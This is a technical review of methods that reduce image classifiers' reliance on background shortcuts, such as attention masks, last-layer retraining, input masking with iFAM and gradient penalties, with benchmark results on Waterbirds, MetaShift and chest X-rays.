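The table gives the average and standard deviation over training runs, in percent. "Pointing" is the energy pointing score, the share of a saliency map that falls on the bird.

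| Test and score | Plain ConvNeXt-tiny | Three masks, 25% | Three masks, 35% | Two masks, 25% | Two masks, 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100%: worst group | 39.6 ± 5.4 | 73.6 ± 4.5 | 77.1 ± 4.4 | 74.0 ± 5.0 | 78.1 ± 2.3 |
| Waterbirds-100%: pointing | 57.2 ± 6.0 | 60.1 ± 1.3 | 57.2 ± 1.3 | 58.0 ± 1.3 | 68.5 ± 3.6 |
| Waterbirds-95%: worst group | 81.6 ± 3.2 | 91.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 92.7 ± 1.2 | 92.3 ± 0.6 |
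| Waterbirds-95%: pointing | 68.3 ± 3.2 | 77.1 ± 5.2 | 63.0 ± 1.2 | 75.0 ± 6.0 | 71.7 ± 6.4 |
| TravelingBirds: accuracy | 59.5 ± 0.8 | 77.1 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 1.3 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
| TravelingBirds: pointing | 74.4 ± 0.6 | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 72.6 ± 1.5 | 85.0 ± 2.0 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |

The figures of 78.1%, 92.7% and 77.4% are each the best of four results, and the best setting differs between tests. Even the worst setting for each test gained 34 points on Waterbirds-100%, 9 on Waterbirds-95% and 11.5 on TravelingBirds. On the original CUB photographs, accuracy with the masks was between 87.8% and 88.6%, compared with 87.9% for the plain network.

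Other networks benefited less. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% rose from 41.3% to 52.2% with three masks, but the standard deviation was 9.1 points. With two masks, accuracy instead fell slightly, to 40.1%. ResNet-101 improved from 36.5% to 38.8% at best. The improvement on TravelingBirds was more consistent, with ResNet-50 rising from 50.2% to 65.2% and ResNet-101 from 19.5% to 45.1%.

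Alshami and colleagues conjecture that a network limited to a few regions will use the features that generalise best, which should be those of the object. On Waterbirds-100%, however, the training objective does not favour the bird over the background, and the same was true for Raghu and colleagues' masks on TravelingBirds. In both cases, the preference for the bird may come from pretraining on ImageNet or from birds being more compact than scenes. If it depends on what each network learned in pretraining, that could explain why ConvNeXt gained so much more than the ResNets, though no experiment tested this.

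### Masking on the way up

Earlier methods placed masks in the bottom-up pathway, so each stage receives only what the previous mask kept. Alshami and colleagues also tried this design, and its accuracy on CUB fell with every extra mask. With a target of 25%, accuracy was 86.2% when only the last stage was masked, 82.5% with the last two masked, and 72.8% with the last three, where the standard deviation was 8.5 points. The top-down version reached 88.8%. The early masks stayed almost completely open despite the area penalty.

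A likely reason is that an early stage has to discard features before the network has recognised anything, and later stages can't recover what it hides. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, though. One of them, by Verelst and Tuytelaars, has connections that carry unmasked features around each mask, and Alshami and colleagues removed these so that hidden positions would stay blank.

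Some of the gain on Waterbirds-95% may come from the extra layers or the extra classification losses rather than from hiding the background. The bottom-up networks' masks hid nothing on this test, yet worst-group accuracy was 85.6% in one version and 87.4% in another, compared with 81.6% for the plain network. The standard deviations are around four points, so these differences could be due to chance. The top-down version without an area penalty hid less than a third of the positions and reached 89.5%. Training the same top-down pathway with every mask fixed open would show how much of the gain comes from masking, but the paper has no such experiment.

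### Birds at the edge and a survey of people

To test whether the masks simply keep the middle of the picture, Alshami and colleagues cropped CUB photographs to put the bird off-centre, sometimes cutting off part of its body. The plain network's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 77.0%, and the masked networks' accuracy fell by about nine, to between 79.1% and 79.3%. In the paper's examples, the masks followed the bird to the edge. The mask estimator has evidently learned to find birds, which Raghu and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian masks left uncertain. But the crops kept the natural backgrounds, so the test doesn't show how well the masks find an off-centre bird in an unfamiliar scene.

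They also asked 107 people to compare Grad-CAM maps from a plain and a masked ConvNeXt. Each person judged 25 of 100 Waterbirds-100% images and picked the map that focused more clearly on the main object. Participants chose the masked network's map in 70.7% of the 2,675 comparisons. The reported significance test treats the comparisons as independent even though the same people and images recur, but a preference this strong is unlikely to be due to chance. The study shows that the maps look right to people, but it doesn't test whether they faithfully reflect what the network uses.

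### Pointing at the bird and being right

The table in *AIM* only partly supports what the paper suggests, that localisation and accuracy improve together. With three masks and a 35% target, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-100% rose by 37.5 points while the pointing score stayed at 57.2. With the same setting, accuracy rose by 9 points on Waterbirds-95% and 12 on TravelingBirds, while the pointing score fell by 5 and 2 points. The paper's text also reports an improvement in pointing of about 30% on Waterbirds-100%, but the best setting in the table raises the score from 57.2 to 68.5, or about 20%.

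A larger set of runs on Waterbirds-95% shows more clearly that a network can handle swapped backgrounds well while most of its saliency map lies off the bird. Alshami and colleagues trained two-mask and three-mask networks, each with seven targets from 10% to 40%. All 14 had a worst-group accuracy between 90.7% and 94.0%, well above the 79.6% of the plain network in this comparison. But their pointing scores ranged from 41.7 to 84.3, and eight were below the plain network's 63.5. The two-mask network was more accurate than the three-mask network at every target but had the lower pointing score at six of the seven. Tighter targets tended to improve both accuracy and pointing score, so the two are somewhat related.

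The score itself may be part of the problem, because it is calculated from a Grad-CAM map of the masked network and not directly from the mask. Other saliency methods gave similar results. On Waterbirds-95%, the two-mask network with a 25% target raised the score from 31.3 to 51.9 with guided backpropagation, and from 46.2 to 76.8 with guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM combined. Guided backpropagation is weak support, since it failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with randomised layers. A hard mask also blocks gradients at the positions it hides, so it would shift a gradient-based map towards the visible positions even if the features there described the water. Scoring the masks directly against the birds' outlines would have been more informative.

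### Does what is visible cause the prediction?

Alshami and colleagues say their networks have a "what you see causes what you get" relationship between features and predictions. This is correct in a narrow sense, because features at hidden positions are zero and add nothing to the sum that the final classifier receives.

But AIM masks features, so a visible position on the bird may still hold information about the lake around it. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that the features of one part of an object encode the whole object in pretrained vision transformers. This mixing could also help explain why AIM's masks reduce accuracy so little on ordinary photographs, where information about the surroundings is useful and may still reach the classifier through the visible positions.

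The background can also affect the prediction through the choice of mask, because the mask estimator uses an average over the entire grid. The estimator trains together with the classifier, as did Jethani and colleagues' selectors, which learned to signal the label through the mask's shape. There is less training pressure to do so here, because the visible features can carry the label themselves, but Alshami and colleagues did not test whether it happens.

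The accuracy on swapped backgrounds is better evidence than the masks that the masked ConvNeXt depends on the background much less than the plain one. Some dependence may remain, since even the best setting misclassified more than a fifth of the birds in the worst group of Waterbirds-100%.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that fails on swapped backgrounds may have learned to recognise the birds anyway. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey:

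| Training images with matching background | Worst group, usual test (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any birds in the wrong habitat could classify the birds when the background was removed. It had learned the features it needed, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. If the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 1.5, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and is misclassified as a landbird. With weights of 1 and 0.1, it scores 0.9 and is classified correctly, although neither feature has changed.

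Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network as usual, then replaces its last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups are equally common. The other layers stay fixed. On ordinary Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. AIM raised the accuracy of the same type of network, a ResNet-50, from 71.1% to only 77.3%. DFR has the advantage of using balanced images with known backgrounds, which AIM doesn't need. If someone can collect such images, retraining one layer takes less computation than training masks and, for this network, works much better.

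Retraining the last layer helps mostly because the new images are better balanced across groups. Researchers had noticed that it sometimes helped even when the new images seemed as unbalanced as the old ones. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining brought large improvements over ordinary training when the new images had a better balance of groups, but none when the balance was the same. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the improvement came from how features cluster late in training.

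Retraining also leaves some of the shortcut in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, where nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin and none of the malignant ones did. Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. In activation maps of single features, they found that the new last layer had dropped features that responded only to patches and kept some that responded only to lesions. But it also kept features that responded to the lesion in pictures without a patch and to the patch in pictures with one, and a single weight can't separate those two responses.

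### Learning where to pool

*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces much of this mixing to global average pooling, a step near the end of most convolutional networks. The last convolutional stage produces a grid of values for each feature, and pooling replaces each grid with its average. Suppose a grid has four positions (head, body, land or water, and sky) and a feature has a value of 0.8 wherever it detects either a waterbird's bill or a lake, and 0 elsewhere. A waterbird on land and a landbird on water both give an average of 0.2, so the last layer can't use this feature to tell the two pictures apart.

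Their method, DAR, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

h[j] = Σ a[j, p] · A[j, p]

A[j, p] is the value of feature j at position p, and a[j, p] is a weight that depends on the image. The weights act as a soft mask on the feature map. If they put 0.9 on the head and share the rest equally, the waterbird on land scores 0.72 and the landbird on water about 0.03. An attention module computes the weights by comparing the features at each position with a set of learned patterns and applying a softmax. It doesn't use the location of each position in the image, so it can't learn to favour the centre. As in DFR, the network first trains normally. The attention module and a new last layer then train on 1,000 balanced images while everything else stays fixed, so DAR needs more than labels.

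Chew and Wang tested the idea on pictures with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. The photograph determined the label, and the digit usually matched it. They replaced one half at a time with the same half of another picture and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ordinary network, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR, compared with 95.6% in a network trained with digits unrelated to the label. Single positions in the last feature maps mostly responded to one half or the other, so features don't always absorb the whole image. But the two halves are large and cleanly separated, unlike a bird and the water around it.

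The main comparison covers six datasets. The figures are accuracies on all test images that break the training pattern, not only on the worst group, for a ResNet-18 trained from random parameters:

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) | DFR (%) | DAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits above photographs | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 | 79.0 |
| Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs) | 89.2 | 95.0 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
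| Waterbirds | 67.4 | 76.7 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Spuco-Animals (four animal classes) | 39.8 | 65.3 | 63.2 | 67.1 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 90.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0 | 82.2 | 87.1 | 89.7 |

DAR beat DFR on every dataset, and Chew and Wang report the same result with a deeper network, with pretraining and with a weaker correlation. On Waterbirds, the lead was only 1.3 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 over three runs, and group DRO did better than both. These Waterbirds figures can't be compared with AIM's or Kirichenko and colleagues' because the network, data split and score are different.

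DAR's advantage doesn't seem to come from having more parameters to train. A version of DFR that also retrained the last convolutional layer had considerably more, and still did worse than DAR on Spuco-Animals. DAR needs the shortcut to be at least partly separate in space from the features that define the class. When the shortcut was the colour of a digit, which covers exactly the same pixels as its shape, DAR did no better than DFR. It would also do no better if the features at a bird's position already included the colour of the lake, since weighting positions can't remove information mixed within a single position.

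## Masking the input instead of the features

AIM hides positions in a feature map after the network has processed the photograph. By then, each position can hold information about other parts of the picture, so hiding the positions over the water may not remove all information about the water. In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues compared masking the photograph with masking the feature map, using the same bird masks for both. They used Waterbird200, where a network trained on ordinary bird photographs has to name the species of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. A vision transformer scored 88.8% with masked images and 74.8% with masked features.

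### The same masks in two places

The masks came from a Mask2Former segmentation network trained on the outlines supplied with CUB. They closely matched the true outlines, with a Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) of 96.1% for birds in ordinary photographs and 91.8% for the pasted birds.

| Network | What the mask hides | Waterbird200, only last layer trained (%) | Waterbird200, all layers trained (%) | Ordinary CUB photographs, all layers trained (%) |
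|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Nothing | 66.0 | 76.2 | 89.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Features | 78.0 | 78.4 | 88.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Image | 80.1 | 87.0 | 90.3 |
| ViT-B | Nothing | 76.6 | 68.4 | 89.4 |
| ViT-B | Features | 76.6 | 74.8 | 90.7 |
| ViT-B | Image | 86.9 | 88.8 | 91.4 |

With only the last layer trained, the convolutional network did nearly as well with masked features as with masked images. Aniraj and colleagues take this as a sign that its pretrained features stay close to the patches they describe. Training every layer added seven points with masked images but almost nothing with masked features. This is probably because the layers before a feature mask still receive the background. On the training photographs, the loss rewards these layers for carrying useful background information into the bird's positions, where the mask doesn't remove it.

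The 14-point difference for the transformer depends partly on which tokens the classifier uses. It was measured with a classifier that combined the average of the patch tokens with the class token, an extra token that collects information from all the patches. With only the patch average, feature masking scored 84.5% and image masking 89.2%, a difference of less than five points. With only the class token, the scores were 80.5% and 88.6%. Image masking scored higher in all three cases, but it is unclear why feature masking did worse with the combination than with either alone.

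Moving the mask closer to the image also helped. ConvNeXt-S scored 77.2% with a mask after its last stage, 81.2% with a mask one stage earlier, and 88.0% with masked images. The larger ConvNeXt-L improved only from 79.4% to 79.7% when the mask moved one stage earlier, but reached 88.2% with masked images.

The classifier needs to train on masked images to get the full benefit of masking. With only the last layer trained, masking the test images raised a transformer's accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, and masking the training images too raised it to 86.9%. ConvNeXt-B improved only from 66.0% to 68.5% when just the test images were masked. Masking ordinary CUB photographs lowered its accuracy on them from 88.0% to 77.5%, probably because it had not been trained on blank backgrounds.

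### How water gets into a feature on the bird

The receptive field of a feature is the part of the image that can affect it. A single 3 by 3 convolution gives each feature a 3 by 3 receptive field, and a second one extends it to 5 by 5. Each time the network shrinks its grid, later layers extend the receptive field faster. By the last stage, a feature on the bird can depend on much of the picture. In a vision transformer, the receptive field covers the whole image from the first layer, because each token can draw on all the others.

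Suppose each patch has two features, one for "bill" and one for "water". A patch on the bird starts with (1, 0) and a patch of lake with (0, 1). In a simplified attention layer, the bird's token gives 70% of its attention to itself and 30% to the lake, which changes its features to (0.7, 0.3). A feature mask then removes the lake's token but leaves the 0.3 in the bird's token. If the mask hides the lake before the first layer instead, the bird token's water feature stays at 0.

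### Following a background through the layers

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how far this mixing goes. They ran a fixed classifier on an image and on an edited copy with the same bird but the opposite type of background. In a separate test for each layer, they replaced the original run's features at the background positions with those from the edited run, then let the remaining layers process the result as usual.

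If s is the original score of the predicted class, s₀ its score for the edited image, and s_l its score after the replacement at layer l, the first measure is

withdrawability = (s − s_l) / (s − s₀)

For example, the score for "waterbird" might be 4.0 with a water background and 1.0 with a land background. If the replacement at an early layer lowers the 4.0 to 1.3, withdrawability is 2.7/3 = 0.9, so changing the background's own positions still removes nearly all of its influence. If the replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 3.7, withdrawability is 0.1.

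The second measure, locality, is the share of the total difference between the two runs' features that lies at background positions. A low value means the difference has spread to other positions, though the classifier may not use it there.

Wang and Lu say that a background is locked in when withdrawability stays at 0.2 or below for three tested layers in a row. They tested Waterbirds and UrbanCars, in which both the scene and an extra object usually match the type of car. Depth runs from 0 at the first tested layer to 1 at the last:

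| Dataset and network | Cases with lock-in (%) | Median depth of lock-in | Locality fell first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8 | 0.61 | 84.7 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 93.1 | 0.57 | 88.5 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2 | 0.66 | 79.6 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 89.4 | 0.62 | 82.9 |

Of the cases in which both changes happened, the last column counts those where locality dropped to half its starting value before lock-in began. The influence of the background or extra object therefore usually spreads before it becomes impossible to remove from its original positions. A mask on the final feature map acts well after that point. Replacing features in random regions, or swapping the background for another of the same type, did not produce the same pattern. When Wang and Lu enlarged the replaced region, lock-in came later but still occurred.

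These percentages apply only to images whose score fell by at least 0.5 when the background or object changed, so they don't show how often classifiers rely on such cues. Some lock-in follows from the design of transformers, because if the classifier uses only the class token, replacing patch tokens after the last layer can't change the answer. But that doesn't explain why lock-in typically began only slightly more than halfway through the network.

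One result from the same experiments seems to count against masking the input. Averaged over the two networks, removing the background from Waterbirds images raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%, but lowered accuracy on birds in their usual habitat from 98.1% to 93.0%. Evidence Reset, another method, did better on the same two measures, with 93.8% and 97.2%. For each image, it chooses a layer before lock-in and uses a small trained network to replace the background's features with an estimate of what they would be without that background. It needs edited image pairs for training and a mask of the background at test time.

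The classifier in this comparison was fixed and had not been trained on edited images. In the 2023 experiments, Aniraj and colleagues trained their classifiers on masked images, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly when they trained all layers. The drop in accuracy that Wang and Lu found may therefore come from editing the input of a classifier that wasn't trained on such edits.

### Finding parts from species labels

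The 2023 method needs outlines to train its segmentation network. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) introduced iFAM, which removes this requirement. One transformer processes the whole image and selects the regions to keep, and a second classifies the image from those regions alone. Both train together using only image labels. The paper was revised in 2026 and has also appeared as *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*.

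The first stage is a method that Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, had developed to divide objects into parts. It starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels. Someone chooses the number of parts, K, and the network learns K + 1 prototypes, which are lists of numbers in the same form as a patch's features. K of them describe parts that all classes share, such as a bird's head or wing, and the last describes the background. Each patch receives a weight for every prototype:

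a[k] = exp(−d[k] + g[k]) / Σ exp(−d[j] + g[j])

Here d[k] is the squared distance between the patch's features and prototype k, g[k] is the random noise that Gumbel-softmax adds, and the sum runs over all prototypes. Without noise, a patch at squared distances of 1 from "head", 3 from "wing" and 4 from "background" gets weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The network then uses these weights to combine the patches' features into one summary for each part. The same classifier scores every summary except the background's, and the average score gives the label. In training, the network randomly drops 30% of the parts so that it can't rely on any single part.

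Labels alone don't produce tidy parts, so six penalties shape them. Aniraj and colleagues removed each penalty in turn from a network with 16 parts, which scored 88.7% on ordinary CUB photographs with all of them in place:

| Penalty | What it discourages | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Parts broken into many small pieces | 80.2 |
| Background presence | Images with no background near the border | 83.6 |
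| Equivariance | Parts that change when the image is moved, turned or resized | 83.7 |
| Entropy | Patches divided between several parts | 88.2 |
| Orthogonality | Parts with similar features | 88.6 |
| Part presence | Parts that appear in no image of a training batch | 89.0 |

The background penalty is especially relevant to shortcuts. It weights positions from 0 at the centre of the image to 0.5 at the middle of an edge and 1 at a corner, and requires the background prototype to cover at least one heavily weighted area in every image. When Aniraj and colleagues removed this penalty, the network treated the background as one of the object's parts. Nothing in Raghu and colleagues' training objective favoured masks that select a bird over masks that select a forest path. This method does favour the object, by assuming that backgrounds reach the edges of photographs. The assumption is mild,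 since the object doesn't have to be in the middle, but it adds information that the labels don't contain.

The method also depends on its pretrained network, because its penalties are not enough to find useful parts without the right pretraining. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, accuracy was above 99% with DINOv2. With a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, training failed and accuracy was between 5% and 8%.

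### Shutting out the hidden patches

On its own, PDiscoFormer applies soft masks to features. Aniraj and colleagues therefore use its parts only to decide which patches the second transformer receives. They assign each patch to a single prototype and merge all the parts into one hard mask s, which is 1 for a patch on any part and 0 for background. The straight-through trick lets the second stage's loss train the first stage through this step.

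The second transformer starts again from the original image. In each layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value, collected in the tables Q, K and V (this K is not the number of parts). The layer compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value a token receives:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M) · V

D is the length of a query. The entry of M for tokens i and j is −∞ if either is hidden, and 0 otherwise. The −∞ gives hidden tokens a weight of exactly zero in every layer.

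This guarantees that the second stage never uses the contents of a hidden patch. The background can still influence which patches the first stage selects, and the mask's shape can encode the label when the networks are trained jointly. Waterbird200 tests part of this risk, because the first stage has to produce a new mask after the background changes. With eight parts, iFAM scored 90.4% on ordinary CUB photographs and 86.2% on the same birds with new backgrounds. An unmasked DINOv2 with all layers trained fell from 91.6% to 68.4%.

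### How much of the gain comes from DINOv2

iFAM's scores are higher than those of most earlier methods, but so are the scores of plain DINOv2 networks. The table separates the two effects, using the best number of parts for each test:

| System | Waterbird200 (%) | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | MetaShift, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet, no mask | not given | 80.7 | 62.5 |
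| DINOv2, fixed, no mask | 76.6 | 88.5 | 72.6 |
| DINOv2, all layers trained, no mask | 68.4 | 95.8 | 76.8 |
| PDiscoFormer, feature masks | 76.8 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| iFAM, input masks | 86.2 | 97.0 | 88.6 |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the improvement comes from pretraining. Replacing the ImageNet-pretrained transformer with DINOv2 adds 15.1 points when all layers are trained, and iFAM adds another 1.2. Aniraj and colleagues write that their method halves the error, but they compare it with an earlier DINOv2 method that scored 94.0%. Relative to their own unmasked network, the error falls from 4.2% to 3.0%. If the worst group is one of the two with 642 test birds, that difference is little larger than chance variation. iFAM also beats AIM by Alshami and colleagues, which scores at most 92.7% on this test, but this is weak evidence about where to put a mask because DINOv2 without any mask beats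 AIM too.

Masking accounts for much more of the gain on the other two tests. On Waterbird200, iFAM is almost ten points ahead of the better unmasked network and within three points of the 88.8% that the transformer reached with masks from the supervised segmentation network. On MetaShift, iFAM leads the unmasked network by 11.8 points. Aniraj and colleagues give 81.0% as the best earlier result on MetaShift, but PDiscoFormer reached 83.6% with eight parts, so iFAM's lead over feature masking is 5 points rather than 7.6. Either figure is uncertain by a few points because the test set has only 259 dogs.

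Pretraining did not reduce the background gap on ImageNet-9. The gap was 6.0 points for the unmasked DINOv2 network and 4.6 for a transformer of the same size trained on ImageNet alone. iFAM's gap was 2.4 points, smaller than DINOv2's because iFAM was more accurate on random backgrounds (91.1% against 87.1%). On backgrounds of the same class, iFAM's accuracy was 93.5%, close to DINOv2's 93.1%.

### Collapsed lungs and drainage tubes

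A pneumothorax is often treated with a tube that drains air from the chest, so many X-rays labelled with the condition show a tube. A classifier that detects tubes finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and may miss the others. Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM on SIIM-ACR, a dataset of pneumothorax X-rays, and calculated the worst-group score on images without tubes. The scores are AUCs multiplied by 100, so 50 is no better than guessing. The pretrained network was RAD-DINO, a version of DINOv2 for chest X-rays.

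| System | All test images | Images without tubes |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, all layers trained, no mask | 92.6 | 54.3 |
| PDiscoFormer, feature masks | 92.6 | 46.7 |
| GEORGE, an earlier method without masks, on a ResNet-50 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| iFAM | 92.1 | 65.9 |
| iFAM with corrections at test time | 91.1 | 69.0 |
| Trained with boxes around the pneumothorax | 92.4 | 72.0 |
| Trained with outlines of the pneumothorax | 93.3 | 82.0 |

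The overall scores are almost identical and would not have revealed the problem. On images without tubes, input masking scored 11.6 points higher than the unmasked network but only 2.5 points higher than GEORGE, which used a weaker pretrained network. Outlines of the condition were far more useful than learned masks, probably because a tube can run through a region that the mask keeps.

Aniraj and colleagues had to switch off the background penalty for X-rays, because a pneumothorax can lie near the border of the image. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of image would have to check whether the relevant region can also lie near the border.

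### Taking iFAM apart

To find out which components matter, Aniraj and colleagues changed one at a time in a version with four parts:

| Version | CUB (%) | Waterbird200 (%) | MetaShift, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| No second stage | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Soft masks | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| One part, no shaping penalties | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| No classification loss in the first stage | 88.9 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
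| Second transformer fixed | 89.1 | 83.7 | 85.0 |
| No dropping of parts in the second stage | 89.9 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

Removing the second stage leaves PDiscoFormer, which masks features, and causes by far the largest drop on both shifted tests. It also removes an entire trainable network, so the drop could reflect lost capacity as well as the position of the mask. Lost capacity is a less likely explanation because the version with a fixed second transformer still beats PDiscoFormer by 7.7 points on Waterbird200 and 9.5 on MetaShift.

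Using soft masks instead of hard ones lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on Waterbird200 and 2.3 on MetaShift. Aniraj and colleagues call the loss significant, but judging by these figures, masking at the input seems to matter much more for accuracy than making the mask completely hard. Gumbel-softmax had already pushed the soft values close to 0 or 1, so the soft masks differed little from hard ones. A hard mask is still needed to guarantee that hidden patches have no influence.

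With one part and no shaping penalties, iFAM becomes an ordinary selector and predictor of the kind that Jethani and colleagues criticised. Its accuracy was slightly higher than the full system's on ordinary CUB photographs, but 5.9 points lower on Waterbird200 and 9.5 points lower on MetaShift. The selector may have kept background regions, or it may have signalled the label to the predictor through the mask's shape; these scores don't show which happened. Restoring the penalties while keeping a single part brought the Waterbird200 and MetaShift scores back up to 84.2% and 86.9%, so the penalties helped more than having several parts did.

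### Removing a part by hand

Because each part tends to cover the same kind of content in every image, a user can look at a few pictures, decide that one part covers something irrelevant, and delete it for the whole dataset. The second stage can use the remaining parts without retraining because it was trained with parts randomly dropped.

On MetaShift, iFAM with eight parts had a worst-group accuracy of only 78.8%. One of its parts mostly covered indoor furnishings, which usually appear with cats in the training images. Deleting this part raised the score to 81.7%, while deleting any of the others lowered it or made no difference. On the X-rays, the harmful part covered the centre of the chest, where drainage tubes are common and pneumothorax is rare. Deleting it raised the score by 1.4 points.

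A second correction removes individual patches. For each part, the user records how far its patches in the training images lie from the prototype and sets a limit that 99% of them fall within. At test time, any patch beyond the limit counts as background. This helps when the model assigns an unfamiliar object, such as a branch in a pasted scene, to a bird part. Together, the two corrections raised the MetaShift score to 83.0% and the X-ray score to 69.0.

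The same corrections added at most 1.3 points to PDiscoFormer on MetaShift and 0.1 on the X-rays. This fits the receptive-field explanation, since deleting a part from a feature map leaves any information about that part that other positions already contain.

The reported gains may be somewhat optimistic. Aniraj and colleagues deleted each part in turn and reported results for the part whose removal helped most. A user without images that have the shortcut removed would have to choose which part to delete by looking at them. On MetaShift, the corrected version with eight parts still scored well below the uncorrected version with four.

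### The cost of a second transformer

Every prediction takes two passes, one to find the parts and one to classify. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, iFAM processed 43 images per second at the size used for birds (518 by 518 pixels) and 151 at 224 by 224. Skipping the hidden patches in the second pass would raise these speeds. Training on ImageNet took 34 hours on eight A100 processors, while training on MetaShift took 11 minutes.

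The user also has to choose the number of parts. On CUB and Waterbirds, where every picture shows a bird, extra parts divide the body more finely and do no harm. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with one part, 86.3% with two, 88.6% with four and 78.8% with eight. A cat or dog apparently doesn't provide enough distinct parts, so the extra ones cover furniture. An ordinary validation set may not reveal this, because the furniture predicts the label there too.

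The first stage also makes more mistakes on unfamiliar backgrounds. On Waterbird200, the selected region and the bird's true region shared 64% of their combined area with four parts and 70% with sixteen. The 2023 segmentation network's Dice score of 91.8% is equivalent to roughly 85% by this measure. iFAM's accuracy was still less than three points lower, so the mask doesn't have to follow the bird's outline closely, as long as it hides most of the background and keeps the features that identify the species.

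Choosing the right object matters more. Aniraj and colleagues also masked images with FOUND, a ready-made method that looks for foreground objects without using class labels. This gave no real benefit over leaving the images unmasked, though it did much better than applying the same masks to the features. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% on MetaShift, compared with 76.8% without masking, and 95.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 95.8%. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that masks from general segmentation models can reduce reliance on backgrounds with no additional training, but only if something reliably picks out the object of interest. In a photograph of a dog on a bench, both are clearly outlined objects, and only the label indicates which one to keep, but even the label isn't enough if every training photograph of a dog includes a bench.

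## Training a classifier to look where a mask says

When the labels don't determine whether a network should use the dog or the bench, a person can mark the dog with a mask that is used only as a target during training. The trained classifier then processes the whole photograph in a single pass, while iFAM needs a new mask for every prediction. But training may change the classifier's saliency map without changing what the classifier relies on.

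### Penalising gradients outside the object

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the loss that GALS and several other methods build on. Let the mask m be 1 for pixels that may matter and 0 for pixels that should not, and let p_k be the probability the network gives to class k. For an image with the correct label y, the loss is

−log p_y + λ₁ · Σ ((1 − m) · ∂/∂x Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

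The first term of the loss rewards correct answers, the second sums the squared gradients over pixels outside the approved region, and the third is an ordinary penalty on large parameters. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients outside the region rather than enlarge those inside it because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients inside should be.

The two-feature classifier from the example of last-layer retraining shows the effect. Its bird input is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, its background input is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the logistic function converts their weighted sum to a probability of "waterbird". If every training bird has the matching background, the weights (1, 1.5) and (2.5, 0) both give a waterbird on water a score of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Their classification losses are therefore identical, but the first pair has a lower penalty on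 large parameters (3.25 against 6.25).

The gradient penalty differs between the two pairs of weights. With two classes, the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to an input is (1 − 2p) times that input's weight. For the background input, the first pair gives a gradient of −0.85 · 1.5 = −1.27 and a penalty of 1.62, while the second pair gives zero for both. If λ₁ is large enough compared with λ₂, the second pair has the lower total loss. It also correctly classifies a waterbird on land, which the first pair misclassifies with a score of −0.5.

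The choice of gradient matters because a penalty on the gradient of the probability itself would barely affect a confident network that used the background. That gradient is p(1 − p) times the weight, which is only about a hundredth of the weight at a probability of 0.99. For the summed logarithms, the factor at the same probability is still 0.98. Ross and colleagues found that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

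They tried the method on pictures of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, all four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned the rule about the corners. When they penalised its gradients at the corners, it learned the rule about the top row instead. This took masks for about 1,000 training images (5% of them), or for only 50 if every training batch included some of the masked images.

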